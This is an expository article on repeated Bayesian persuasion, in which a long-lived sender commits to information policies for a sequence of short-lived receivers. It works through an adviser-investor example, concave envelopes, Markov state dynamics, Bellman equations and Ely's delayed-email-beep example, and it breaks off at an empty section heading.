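# Repeated Persuasion with a Stream of Receivers

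## One-shot persuasion and the repeated model

Repeated persuasion with a stream of receivers is a problem in economic theory and game theory. A sender stays for many periods and can learn a fact that affects everyone's payoffs. Receivers arrive one after another, and each acts once, based on her beliefs at the time, then leaves. The sender cannot pay or compel them. He controls only what they learn, and he chooses in advance a rule for releasing information. The problem is to find the rule that is best for him over all periods.

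The theory goes back to the 1960s, when Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how a player who knows more than his opponent should use that knowledge when the two play the same game repeatedly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) applied similar mathematics to a single encounter between a sender and a receiver. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014) and *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) then independently studied senders who send messages over time about a changing state.

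In the running example, an adviser earns a fee every time an investor puts money into a venture. The venture is either good or bad. The investor gains 1 from a good venture and loses 1 on a bad one, so she invests when the probability of good is at least 0.5. The adviser wants her to invest either way.

### The one-shot problem

The state ω is the unknown fact, in this case whether the venture is good or bad. The sender and receiver share a prior p, the probabilities they assign to the states before any message is sent. Let the prior probability that the venture is good be 0.3. The sender chooses a message rule π, which sets the probability π(s | ω) of sending each message s in each state ω. Laboratory tests and school grading policies are examples of such rules.

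Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of events. The sender chooses the rule and the receiver observes which rule he chose. Only then does chance settle the state and, through the rule, the message. The receiver sees the message, revises her belief and acts. She does the revising by Bayes' rule. Message s comes up with total probability λ(s) = Σ p(ω) π(s | ω), summing over the states, and after seeing it she gives state ω the posterior probability

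q(ω) = p(ω) π(s | ω) / λ(s).

Without advice, the investor's belief that the venture is good stays at 0.3 and she keeps her money, so the adviser earns nothing. If he always tells her the truth, she invests when the venture is good, which is 30 percent of the time. He can do better if he always says "invest" when the venture is good and sometimes says it when the venture is bad. In the bad case, he says "invest" with probability 3/7 and "don't invest" otherwise.

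Of 100 ventures, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The sender says "invest" for all 30 good ventures and for 3/7 of the bad ones, which adds another 30. An investor who hears "invest" has a posterior of exactly 0.5 that the venture is good, and she invests. She stays out of the other 40, which are all bad. She therefore invests with probability 0.6, compared with 0.3 under full disclosure and 0 if the sender discloses nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers in their example of a prosecutor and a judge, in which the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent but convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

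The adviser can say "invest" in at most 3/7 of the bad cases. If he said it in half of them, he would be recommending 30 good ventures and 35 bad ones, the posterior would drop to about 0.46, and nobody would follow the advice. At 3/7 the investor is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that she then does what the adviser prefers. This assumption matters little, since an adviser who says "invest" in slightly fewer bad cases makes her strictly prefer investing and still earns almost 0.6.

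The investor is never fooled, because she knows the rule and her beliefs are correct given what she hears. But half of her investments win 1 and half lose 1, so on average she does no better than if the adviser had said nothing. Full disclosure would have earned her 0.3 per venture.

### What commitment does

All of this depends on the adviser sticking to his rule. The rule requires him to say "don't invest" in four out of seven bad cases, and each time he would rather say "invest". If he could choose his words after seeing the state and said "invest" every time, the investor would learn nothing from his advice, her belief would stay at 0.3, and she would never invest. Commitment means that the sender fixes the rule beforehand, the receiver knows it, and the sender follows it.

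Kamenica and Gentzkow grant that commitment is a strong assumption but argue that it is weaker than it looks. Sometimes the law imposes it. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and they disclose the rest willingly. Drug companies must register a trial's design before they collect data. The equilibrium outcomes are also the same if the sender sees the test result privately and may release only part of it, as long as the receiver knows which test he ran and can verify what he releases. Where a sender cannot commit, the commitment solution gives an upper bound on what he can gain from any form of communication.

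The question of broken promises hardly arises under another reading of the model. Renault and colleagues point out that their adviser need not know the state. He can instead choose a statistical experiment whose outcome is public, and this choice replaces the message rule without changing the mathematics.

### The splitting lemma

In the example, the investor's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after one message and falls to 0 after the other. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, equals the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This is true of every message rule, because a receiver who expected the next message to raise her belief on average should have raised it already.

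Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma is the converse. Take any lottery over beliefs whose mean is the prior, in which belief qₛ comes up with probability λₛ. Some message rule produces exactly that lottery. Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves it in one line, by writing the rule down:

π(s | ω) = λₛ qₛ(ω) / p(ω).

To check it, multiply both sides by p(ω) and sum over the states. The probabilities in qₛ add up to one, so message s occurs with probability λₛ, as it should. Put the rule into Bayes' formula and the p(ω) cancels, leaving the posterior qₛ(ω). And in any one state the probabilities of the different messages add up to one, because the beliefs qₛ average to p. (A state with prior probability zero never occurs, so the sender can choose anything there.)

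The adviser's rule follows from the formula. He wants the belief to be 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the probability of "invest" is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1 in the good state and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7 in the bad state.

So choosing a message rule is equivalent to choosing a split of the prior, and economists use the two descriptions interchangeably, as in *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026). The second is usually far easier to work with, because the sender only has to choose which beliefs to produce and how often, subject to the constraint that they average to the prior.

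### The concave envelope

The function u(q) gives the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief q. This payoff depends only on q, because q determines her action and, since Bayesian beliefs are right on average, also gives the probability of each state when she acts. For the adviser, u(q) is 0 when the probability of good is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or more. A split that produces belief qₛ with probability λₛ gives him an expected payoff of Σ λₛ u(qₛ).

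When the prior is split into two beliefs, the expected value of u is the height of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph of u, measured at the prior. The adviser's line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

The concave envelope of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. For the adviser, it equals 2q for beliefs q up to 0.5 and 1 for higher beliefs. The value of cav u at the prior is the highest payoff the sender can get.

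The sender cannot get more than cav u at the prior. For any split he picks, each u(qₛ) is at most cav u(qₛ), so his payoff is at most Σ λₛ cav u(qₛ). Because cav u is concave, this average is at most cav u at the average belief, which is the prior.

The sender can also get that much. Let V(p) be the best payoff from splitting p. V is nowhere below u, since the sender can stay silent. To see that V is also concave, take a belief between p′ and p″. The sender can split it into those two and then split each of them optimally. Together these steps are a single split of the original belief, and its payoff is the corresponding weighted average of V(p′) and V(p″), so V at the original belief is at least that average. V is therefore at least as large as the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

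Payoffs that rise and fall with the belief work the same way. *Markovian persuasion* (Lehrer and Shaiderman, 2026) uses a payoff function u that peaks at 0.6 when the belief is 0.3 and at 0.75 when the belief is 0.75, and is zero at 0.5. If the receiver starts at 0.5, the sender earns nothing by revealing nothing. The line between the two peaks has height 2/3 at 0.5, and the sender earns this amount on average by moving the belief to 0.3 with probability 5/9 and to 0.75 with probability 4/9.

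The sender gains from persuasion exactly when cav u lies above u at the prior. He should say nothing if u is concave everywhere and reveal everything if it is convex everywhere, but most cases of interest are neither. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains if (i) there is some news he would want to share if he had it, and (ii) the receiver strictly prefers her current choice, so that a slightly worse belief leaves her action unchanged. Because of the second condition, saying "don't invest" does the adviser no harm, since the investor was going to stay out anyway. When the prior is 0.5 or higher, the first condition fails and the adviser does best to say nothing.

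### Many periods

In the repeated model, the adviser stays while investors come and go. Before the first period, he commits to an information policy, a rule that gives the probability of each message for every state and every history. Each period then follows essentially the same order as in Shaiderman (2025), *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, with arrivals and departures added.

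1. The state takes its value for the period.
2. The sender observes it.
3. He sends a message, with the probabilities that his policy fixes for this state and this history.
4. The current receiver, who came in with prior pₜ, updates to the posterior qₜ and acts.
5. Both collect their payoffs, and the receiver leaves.
6. The next receiver arrives. If she knows the earlier messages, her prior is pₜ₊₁ = qₜM.

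M in the last step is the transition matrix of a Markov state, a state whose next value depends only on its present one. M contains the probability of each next value given the present one, and multiplying a belief by M carries it forward one period. Suppose a good market stays good with probability 0.65 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.15. A belief q that the market is good then becomes 0.15 + 0.5q. If the first investor starts at 0.3 and hears nothing, the second also starts at 0.3, because 0.3 is the stationary probability of a good market, which the transition leaves unchanged. But if the first investor hears "invest" and ends at 0.5, the second starts at 0.4, and if the first hears "don't invest" and ends at 0, the second starts at 0.15.

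The repeated problem is harder than a string of one-shot problems because a message that earns the adviser a fee today also shapes the belief with which tomorrow's investor arrives. Renault and colleagues describe a trade-off in which disclosing information may raise the adviser's current payoff but gives up part of his advantage in later periods whenever successive states are correlated.

Much of the literature models a single receiver who stays forever and cares only about the present. The sender faces the same problem with a stream of receivers who each act once and have seen every past message. Each of these receivers maximises her current payoff because she has no later periods to consider, and she holds the same belief as a receiver who had been there from the start. The sender's payoff in period t is therefore u(qₜ) in both cases, with the same qₜ. Lehrer and Shaiderman offer two settings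 that fit: an online market in which buyers share a memory of past information, and a political party or media outlet that addresses a large anonymous public.

The equivalence requires that receivers remember the messages and learn about the state only from the sender. If the first investor could tell the second how her investment turned out, the adviser would no longer control what the second one knows. In Lehrer and Shaiderman's model, the receiver does not even observe her own payoffs. A single investor who cared about the future might behave differently, for instance by refusing to invest until the adviser told her more. Renault and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria may exist and set them aside by assuming that she invests whenever her expected payoff is nonnegative.

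### Where the models differ

The most important difference is how the state changes over time. At one extreme, the state is drawn independently each period from the same prior. *Information Bargaining* (2025) calls this "vanilla repetition"; there the sender also announces a new message rule at the start of every round instead of a single policy for all of them. At the other extreme, in Aumann and Maschler's games, the state is drawn once and never changes. A Markov state with transition matrix M covers both extremes and the cases between them. If every row of M is the same, the past carries no information about the present; if M is the identity matrix, the state stays fixed. In all of these cases the state changes, if at all, independently of the receivers' actions. In some models their actions also affect the state, which gives the sender a second reason to care what today's receiver does.

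Models also differ in what later receivers see. If messages are public, each receiver inherits the beliefs of those before her, as in the timeline above. If messages are private, only the current receiver sees the sender's message, and the modeler must make a separate assumption about what she knows of the past.

Then there is the sender's attitude to time. Under discounting he maximises the expected value of

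(1 − δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹ u(qₜ), summing over t = 1, 2, 3, …

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 the first period has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081. The factor (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to one, so an adviser who gets 0.6 in every period has a total of 0.6, and the total is directly comparable with the one-shot payoff. At δ = 0 only the first receiver counts, and the problem is the one-shot problem again, with value cav u at the prior. Other authors use the plain average over a number of periods, or the long-run average, in which no single period matters.

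In Renault and colleagues' model, the market condition follows a Markov chain and the adviser's messages are public. The model is more general than the running example because it allows any finite number of market conditions, each with its own net return to the investor. She invests when the expected return is not negative. The adviser collects a fixed fee each time she invests, so he maximises the discounted frequency of investment. He controls only how much she learns, since he cannot manipulate the messages once he has chosen the rule.

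*Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) makes the opposite choice on nearly every point. Its motivating case is a ride-hailing platform such as Uber or Lyft, which sees demand across the city and privately recommends to each driver whether to move somewhere else. A driver follows the recommendation only if doing so is her best choice given her beliefs. The platform maximises its long-run average reward. Each driver's decision also changes the state, because moving her car alters the supply and demand that the next driver faces. Drivers also start with different information. One who recently dropped off a passenger in a district has a slightly outdated idea of demand there, and the platform has to allow for this when it asks her to go back.

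## When repetition changes nothing

In some versions of the repeated model, the adviser can earn the one-shot value, cav u at the prior, in every period but never more, however patient he is. This holds both when the state is new every period and when it never changes, although he has to behave quite differently in the two cases.

### A new state every period

Suppose a different venture comes up each period and is good with probability 0.3, regardless of the earlier ones. Both rows of M are then (0.3, 0.7), so qM is (0.3, 0.7) for every belief q. An investor who has read all the old messages may know a lot about the old ventures, but that doesn't help her judge her own, so she starts with a belief of 0.3 that it is good.

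The adviser therefore faces the same problem each period. Today's message has no effect on tomorrow's investor, so he loses nothing by persuading today's investor as often as he can. He repeats the one-shot rule and earns 0.6 per period.

Renault and colleagues treat independent draws as the λ = 0 end of a family of Markov states, where λ measures how much of a belief carries over from one day to the next. Without further messages, a belief's distance from the stationary distribution is multiplied by λ each day. In the earlier example of a market that stays good with probability 0.65 and turns from bad to good with probability 0.15, λ is 0.5. As λ approaches 1, the state hardly ever changes.

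The adviser gains nothing by linking the periods, for example by making his message about the second venture depend on the quality of the first, because an investor's posterior about her own venture averages 0.3 under any policy. Linking can help a sender whose choice of messages is restricted. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017), the sender has to use an imperfect channel, and its capacity limits how much the receiver can learn. The best split within that limit gives an upper bound on his payoff, and he gets closer to the bound as the two play more copies of the same game.

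### One state for ever

Now suppose there is only one venture, and it is permanently good or bad. The adviser knows which, and investors decide one after another whether to invest in it. Messages are public and M is the identity matrix, so each investor starts with the belief her predecessor ended with.

Each message splits the current belief into posteriors whose average equals that belief, so the sequence of posteriors is a martingale. Averaged over everything the adviser might have said by period t, the posterior is still 0.3. All his messages up to period t therefore amount to one split of the prior, and no split of 0.3 gives him an expected payoff above cav u(0.3) = 0.6.

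The adviser can earn an expected 0.6 in every period with a single message. He applies the one-shot rule to the first investor and then reveals nothing more, which, as *Persuading while Learning* (2024) notes, keeps the receivers' belief where it is. With probability 0.6 the belief goes to 0.5 and every investor invests, and with probability 0.4 it goes to 0 and nobody does. If the ventures were independent, about 60 of every 100 investors would invest. A risk-averse adviser would prefer that, but the adviser in the model cares only about the expected total, which is the same in both cases.

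The silence is essential. Suppose he applied the one-shot rule afresh to each investor, saying "invest" with probability 3/7 in every period if the venture was bad. He would soon say "don't invest" about a bad venture, and because he would never say it about a good one, everyone would then know the truth. The second investor would invest with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)² = 0.43 and the third with probability 0.36. This probability falls towards 0.3, the same as if he told the truth from the start.

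He would also lose something by revealing a little more later. To earn 0.6 in a given period, he needs the posterior to be either 0 or 0.5. If the belief is between 0 and 0.5, the investor stays out even though the venture may be good. If it is above 0.5, she is more confident than she needs to be to invest, and he could have persuaded investors more often by being less convincing. Once the belief reaches 0.5, its expected value must stay at 0.5, so it cannot move if 0 and 0.5 are the only values allowed.

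The same policy works for other payoff functions, because the one-shot solution always leads to beliefs at which u equals cav u, where a further split cannot help. The payoff function with peaks of 0.6 at belief 0.3 and 0.75 at belief 0.75 is an example. If the state is fixed and the prior is 0.5, the sender splits the prior once and then earns either 0.6 or 0.75 in every period, for an expected payoff of 2/3 per period.

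All this assumes that the adviser has his information at the start. *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019) studies a principal who obtains information only gradually, for as long as she funds research, while an agent acts in each period. If she is patient enough, the one-shot persuasion model still approximates well what she reveals and earns.

### Private messages

The limit is the same if each investor sees only her own message. An investor's posterior, averaged over everything she might have heard, is 0.3 whether she knows all, some or none of the past. The adviser therefore cannot earn more than 0.6 from her.

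He can now apply the one-shot rule separately to each investor, because each starts at 0.3. If the venture is good, everyone invests. If it is bad, each investor invests with probability 3/7. With 100 investors, all of them invest in 30 percent of cases and about 43 invest in the rest, for an average of 60. This policy revealed the truth when messages were public, but it does no harm here. He could also send everyone the same message, which would reproduce the all-or-nothing outcome and earn 0.6 as well.

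Hiding past messages is not enough if investors can see what their predecessors did, because anyone who invested must have heard "invest". *Herd Design* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies a sender who designs private signals for a sequence of agents. The problem reduces to one-shot persuasion if the agents cannot observe each other, but if they can, they may learn from earlier choices, which can hurt the sender. *Persuading Crowds* (Lorecchio, 2022) proves that the sender gains nothing by hiding old messages even when receivers see earlier actions and have their own information.

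### A bound for any state that moves on its own

Most Markov states lie between these two cases. The state changes, but not completely, and the receivers' actions do not affect it. The argument from the martingale still gives a limit for each period:

- E[qₜ | pₜ] = pₜ, because a message only splits the receiver's prior.
- pₜ₊₁ = qₜM, because the state may move between periods.
- Together these give E[qₜ₊₁] = E[qₜ]M, and since E[q₁] = p, it follows that E[qₜ] = pMᵗ⁻¹.

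The last expression is the drifted prior, the belief of someone who knows how the state evolves but has never heard a message. It does not depend on the policy. Since u is nowhere above cav u, and cav u is concave,

E[u(qₜ)] ≤ E[cav u(qₜ)] ≤ cav u(pMᵗ⁻¹).

So the payoff in period t is at most the one-shot value at the drifted prior. Renault and colleagues add up these limits with discounting, so the sender's total discounted payoff is at most (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹ cav u(pMᵗ⁻¹).

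In the market with λ = 0.5, suppose the first investor thinks a good market has probability 0.1. The drifted prior is then 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.275 in the first four periods and rises towards 0.3. The most the adviser can earn in those periods is 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and with δ = 0.9 his total is at most 0.53. If the first investor starts at 0.9 instead, the drifted prior is 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.375, and the limits on his earnings are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.75. In both cases the limits approach 0.6. If she starts at the stationary probability of 0.3, the limit is 0.6 in every period, as it is for independent or fixed ventures. Lehrer and Shaiderman characterise the combinations of u and M for which a patient sender can reach this limit.

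### How repetition comes to matter

Repetition can change the one-shot solution in four ways.

One is that beliefs carry over while the state changes. The bound applies to each period separately, and the sender may be unable to reach it in every period. Consider a market in which a good period never follows another good one, while a bad period is followed by a good one with probability 2/3. The stationary probability of good is 0.4, so the adviser can earn at most 0.8 in any period. To earn 0.8 from the first investor, he has to move her belief to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2. By the next period, these beliefs have drifted to 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. At 1/3, he can get the second investor to invest with probability 2/3. At 2/3, she invests anyway, but she is more confident than necessary, which gains him nothing. His second payoff is therefore at most 0.8 × 2/3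 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.73. The greedy policy incurs this loss because it maximizes the first payoff.

Receivers' actions can also move the state, as the drivers' decisions do in the model of Iyer and colleagues. The adviser's policy then affects the average belief itself, and the drifted prior no longer limits him. Suppose all investors are offered the same venture, and a good venture turns bad with probability 0.5 each time someone invests in it. If the adviser persuades the first investor as often as he can, the second investor's belief averages 0.15. If he says nothing to the first investor, it stays at 0.3. He may then want to persuade today's investor less often so that the venture is more likely to be good tomorrow. If investment improved ventures, he would have a reason to persuade today's investor more often.

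Actions can create information even when they don't change the state. In Lorecchio's example, a financial adviser recommends an asset of fixed quality to a sequence of clients whose prior is 0.5. Each client sees what earlier clients did and has a private signal about the asset that is correct with probability 0.8. With a single client, the adviser does best by moving her belief to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. At 0.8, the client invests even if her own signal is bad, because a bad signal only lowers her belief to 0.5. At 0.2, she invests only if her signal is good, which happens with probability 0.32. The adviser earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66.

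He cannot earn this in every period. When the belief is 0.2, the next client can infer her predecessor's signal from what she did, so the belief moves to 0.5 or about 0.06 even if the adviser says nothing. He could avoid this by moving the belief to 0.8 or 0 in the first period. No private signal changes a client's choice at either belief, and he earns 0.625 in every period. By Lorecchio's formula, the best policy is worth 0.630 at a discount factor of 0.9, and its value falls to 0.625 as the adviser becomes more patient. If the private signals are correct at most 71 percent of the time (1/√2), the best one-shot policy already moves the belief to points where private signals don't change choices, and repetition again changes nothing.

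Finally, receivers may get news from outside. Lehrer and Shaiderman (2022), in *Markovian Persuasion with Stochastic Revelations*, assume that in each period, after the receiver has acted, the state leaks out with a fixed probability. How much a leak hurts the adviser depends on how long the news stays relevant. If each period has its own venture, a leak never lowers his payoff, because the venture it concerns is gone. If there is a single fixed venture, one leak ends his influence for good. From then on people invest only if the venture is good, so he earns 0.3 on average. Since a leak is certain to come eventually, an extremely patient adviser can expect only 0.3, however rare leaks are.

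The market with λ = 0.5 lies in between. After a leak the next investor starts at 0.65 or 0.15, and she invests with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 instead of 0.6. One period later the adviser is back to 0.6 on average, unless there has been another leak. With leaks in a tenth of all periods, his long-run average is 0.591. Lehrer and Shaiderman show that, in general, a very patient sender should act between leaks like a sender who faces no leaks but discounts the future, with a discount factor equal to the probability that the state does not leak in a given period. This is because a leak wipes out the effect of everything he has said.

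Outside news has a further effect if the receiver can wait for it. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2021), in *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, give the example of a lawyer whose firm must make her a partner by a certain year or dismiss her. Unlike a short-lived receiver, the firm stays throughout, and neither side can commit to future choices. The lawyer can ask judges for extremely favourable outcomes, which tests her ability, or seek low-risk, low-reward agreements with prosecutors, which makes her harder to evaluate. But the firm also learns from her court record, which she does not fully control and which is better on average for better lawyers. Early on, the firm promotes her only if it is very confident in her ability, because it can wait to learn more. As the deadline approaches, waiting is worth less and the firm settles for less confidence. The lawyer therefore has a reason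 to keep the firm uncertain and try to persuade it near the deadline. By waiting, she risks good results making the firm more confident than it needs to be, which does not help her.

Bizzotto and colleagues find that the result depends on what outside signals can prove. If they can prove that she is good, she does best to reveal enough in the first period for the firm to decide at once. If they can only prove that she is bad, she may hold back, but only when both sides are patient, the signals are moderately accurate and the deadline is near. A later deadline can lead to an earlier decision because it gives her a reason to reveal more at the start.

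## The receivers' belief as the state of a dynamic programme

The drifted prior limits what the adviser can earn in each period, but he often cannot reach the limit in every period and has to give up earnings in some periods to earn more in others. To find the best trade-off, Ely and Renault and colleagues rewrote his problem as a dynamic programme, in which a decision maker steers a changing quantity and earns an amount in each period that depends on it. Here that quantity is the receivers' public belief.

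The adviser's history contains every market condition he has seen and every message he has sent, but only the belief p that the next investor brings with her matters from then on. By the splitting lemma, he can choose exactly those lotteries over beliefs that average to p. If a message moves the belief to q, he earns u(q), and the investor after her starts from f(q) = qM, the belief after drift. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore leave him with the same choices and the same prospects, so he has no reason to treat them differently.

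### The equation

Let V(p) be the most the adviser can earn from now on, in discounted terms, when the investor's belief before today's message is p. Suppose the message moves her belief to q. He earns u(q) today, with weight 1 − δ, and tomorrow he faces an investor with belief f(q), which is worth V(f(q)) to him, with weight δ. Having an investor with belief q is therefore worth

W(q) = (1 − δ)u(q) + δV(f(q)).

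His task today is to split p so that the average of W is as high as possible. This is the one-shot problem with W in place of u, and its solution is the concave envelope of W. Hence

V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V∘f)],

where V∘f is the function that takes q to V(f(q)). Economists call an equation of this kind, which defines the value of a problem in terms of the value of the same problem one period later, a Bellman equation.

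The equation reproduces the results of the previous section. If the state is new every period, f(q) is the same for all q, so the second term is a constant and the adviser just concavifies u. If the state never changes, f(q) = q, and V = cav u solves the equation because W then lies between u and cav u and touches cav u wherever u does, so its concave envelope is cav u.

### Why the equation has one solution

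V appears on both sides, so the equation does not give V directly. But one can guess some function V, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in and repeat. Write TV for the right-hand side computed from the guess V. Ely proves that T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together, and his proof needs only two facts:

- If one guess is nowhere below another, the same holds after applying T, because raising a function cannot lower its envelope.
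- Adding a constant c to the guess adds exactly δc to the result, because only the future term contains V and it has weight δ.

If two guesses differ by at most d at every belief, the first is at most the second plus d. After T is applied to both, the first is at most the second plus δd, and the same holds with the two swapped, so each application multiplies the bound on the gap by δ. With δ = 0.9, a gap of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any bounded guess.

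The solution has any property that is preserved by each round and by the limit. Ely uses this to extend a one-shot result. If u and the guess are both convex, W is convex and its envelope is a straight line, which is also convex. The true V is therefore a straight line, and the sender does best to reveal everything in every period. If u is concave, the same reasoning shows that he should never reveal anything.

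Between these cases the best message can differ from the one-shot message. In Ely's example of a monopolist, u is concave at low beliefs and convex at high ones, and without news the belief falls towards 0. When the belief is at 1, the monopolist sends a stream of messages that either leave it there or drop it to a low target, after which he sends no more messages. The target is about 0.058, compared with about 0.031 in the one-shot problem with the same u.

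### Why disclosure never helps later

V is a concave envelope, so it is concave. Drift is linear, so V∘f is concave as well. For any split of p into beliefs qₛ with probabilities λₛ, Jensen's inequality then gives

Σ λₛ V(f(qₛ)) ≤ V(f(p)).

The right-hand side is the value of the future if the adviser says nothing today. Renault and colleagues explain that no message can raise this value, because the adviser can always release tomorrow whatever he might have released today. Releasing it today can lower the value, however. In the market where a good period never follows another good one, it reduced the second payoff from 0.8 to about 0.73.

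A message can thus benefit the adviser only through today's fee. If today's investor would invest anyway, he gains nothing from a message and may as well keep quiet. If she would otherwise stay out, he must weigh today's gain against the later loss, which depends on how sharply V bends between the beliefs he creates and is zero if V∘f is straight between them.

### Ely's email example

A worker sits at her desk with an empty inbox. Mail arrives at random at rate λ, and she stops to check once her belief that mail is waiting exceeds p*. The principal, who controls the computer's notifications, wants her to keep working. He can commit to any rule for when the computer beeps.

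Let λ be one email per hour and p* be 0.5. If the computer never beeps, the probability that an email has arrived by time t is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which reaches 0.5 at t = ln 2 hours, so she works for about 42 minutes.

If the computer beeps whenever an email comes, she works until the first one arrives, which takes an hour on average. Until she hears the beep, she is certain that the inbox is empty.

The principal might also let each mail trigger a beep only with probability z. Beeps then come at rate λz. While she hears nothing, her belief rises more slowly than under silence, since only the mails that do not beep can be waiting, and it reaches p* at ω = −ln(1 − p*)/(λ(1 − z)). She stops at the first beep or at ω, whichever comes first. Ely's formula for her expected working time is

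[1 − (1 − p*)^(z/(1 − z))] / (λz).

At z = 0.5 this is 1, no better than a beep for every mail. It peaks at about 1.17 when z is near 0.79. For example, if four mails in five beep, she works until ω, almost three and a half hours, with probability 1/16, and she works 0.9375/0.8 = 1.17 hours on average.

The best policy is to beep for every mail, but 0.69 hours (42 minutes) late. No beep can sound before then, so her belief climbs to 0.5 just as it does under silence. If she has heard nothing by some later time t, no mail had come by t − 0.69, or the computer would have beeped by now. She knows nothing about the last 0.69 hours, and the chance that mail came in that time is 1 − e^(−0.69) = 0.5, whatever t is. Her belief therefore stays at exactly 0.5, and because she stops only when it exceeds 0.5, she works until the beep. On average she waits an hour for the mail and another 0.69 hours for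 the beep, 1.69 in total.

| Policy | Her belief that mail is waiting, while she works | Expected working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Immediate beep | Stays at 0 | 1.00 |
| Best random beep | Rises slowly from 0, to at most 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Beep delayed by 0.69 hours | Rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays there | 1.69 |

With a delay of half an hour, her belief never passes 0.39 and she works for 1.5 hours on average. If the principal chooses a full hour instead, her belief passes 0.5 after 42 minutes, she checks, and he is back to 0.69 hours of work.

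The drifted-prior bound implies that no policy can keep her working for more than 1.69 hours on average. If she hears nothing, her belief at time t that mail has come is 1 − e⁻ᵗ. The concave envelope of u is 1 for beliefs up to 0.5 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at belief 1, so the probability that she is working at time t is at most 1 in the first 0.69 hours and at most 2e⁻ᵗ afterwards. These bounds add up over time to 0.69 + 1 hours. Under the delayed beep, she works for the first 0.69 hours and is still working at a later time t if no mail came before t − 0.69, which has probability 2e⁻ᵗ. The policy reaches the bound at every moment, so it is optimal whatever the principal's discount rate.

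The principal does not need to remember when the mail came. He can keep the computer silent for 0.69 hours, then let it beep at random while mail is waiting, at a rate of λ/p*, or twice an hour. The receiver's belief again stays at 0.5, and the beep comes at the same time on average.

Horner and Skrzypacz, in their survey of learning and experimentation, note that this email problem is formally an investment problem of the kind Renault and colleagues study. Working corresponds to investing, with a gain of p*/(1 − p*) if the inbox is empty and a loss of 1 if it is not. At p* = 0.5 these are the payoffs of the running example. So if the adviser's venture starts out good and turns permanently bad after a year on average, he should announce the collapse about eight months late. Investors who arrive one after another and know that he has said nothing so far will keep investing until he does, for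 1.69 years on average.

### Continuous time

The email example runs in continuous time, so it needs a version of the Bellman equation without periods. Here V is the total discounted payoff, without the factor that turns it into an average. Ely cuts time into periods of length h and discounts by e^(−rh) from one period to the next. Over one period the belief ν moves by (dν/dt)h, so the future is worth about V(ν) + V′(ν)(dν/dt)h. After an optimal message, V at the new belief is on average equal to V at the old one, since a second message sent immediately afterwards could not add anything. He can therefore move the V terms to the left, divide by h and let h shrink to zero, which leaves

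rV = cav[u + V′ · dν/dt].

The left side is the return on the sender's total value at interest rate r. The brackets contain the two sources of that return, the payoff u that he collects now and the change in value as the belief drifts.

In the worker example, the belief's drift is λ(1 − ν). At belief p* the worker produces a payoff of 1 per hour until a beep, which arrives at rate λ, so V(p*) = 1/(r + λ). Above p*, V is a straight line that falls to 0 at belief 1, because the principal splits any such belief between p* and 1. The line's slope is −V(p*)/(1 − p*), so at p* the term in brackets is 1 − λ/(r + λ) = r/(r + λ), which equals rV(p*) as required.

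Below p*, V is strictly concave, so any message would lower the principal's payoff and silence is the only optimal choice. With periods of fixed length, V is piecewise linear and several policies are optimal. The value function of the immediate beep does not satisfy the equation. It is a straight line from 1/(r + λ) at belief 0 to 0 at belief 1, and applying the right-hand side of the equation to it produces a kink at p*. With r = 0.1, the immediate beep is worth 0.91 to the principal at the start of the day, and the delayed beep is worth 1.52.

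### When mail can disappear

In the basic example the state changes only once, but Ely also lets it switch back, as if a colleague sometimes cleared the inbox. If the worker's belief would settle at or below p* when she hears nothing, the principal soon has nothing more to do, because the worker will work for ever once her belief has come down to p*. The interesting case is when it would settle above p*.

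The principal still splits any belief above p* between p* and 1, but the belief no longer stays at 1 by itself. A worker who has just heard a beep knows that mail is waiting, but also that it will disappear at some point. The principal now wants to bring her back to work. The best message for this is an all-clear that the computer always gives the moment the mail disappears and sometimes gives while the mail is still there. Until she hears it, she is certain that mail is waiting.

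Suppose mail comes at rate 1 per hour and a full inbox is cleared at rate 0.5, so that without news the worker's belief that the inbox is full settles at 2/3. With p* = 0.5, half of the all-clears must be false, so each one lowers her belief to exactly 0.5. While she is idle, all-clears, true and false together, come once an hour on average. She then works until the next beep, two hours later on average. She therefore works two thirds of the time, which is again the limit from the concave envelope, (1 − 2/3)/0.5.

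In another variant, she stops only when she thinks it likely enough that at least two mails are waiting. The best policy is still a delayed beep, now for the second mail, but the delay shrinks during the day. With the same numbers, the delay can be 1.68 hours at first, because both mails would have to arrive within it. As time passes without a beep, she becomes more certain that one mail is already there and only one more is needed, so the delay falls towards 0.69 hours.

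### Choosing only how often to report

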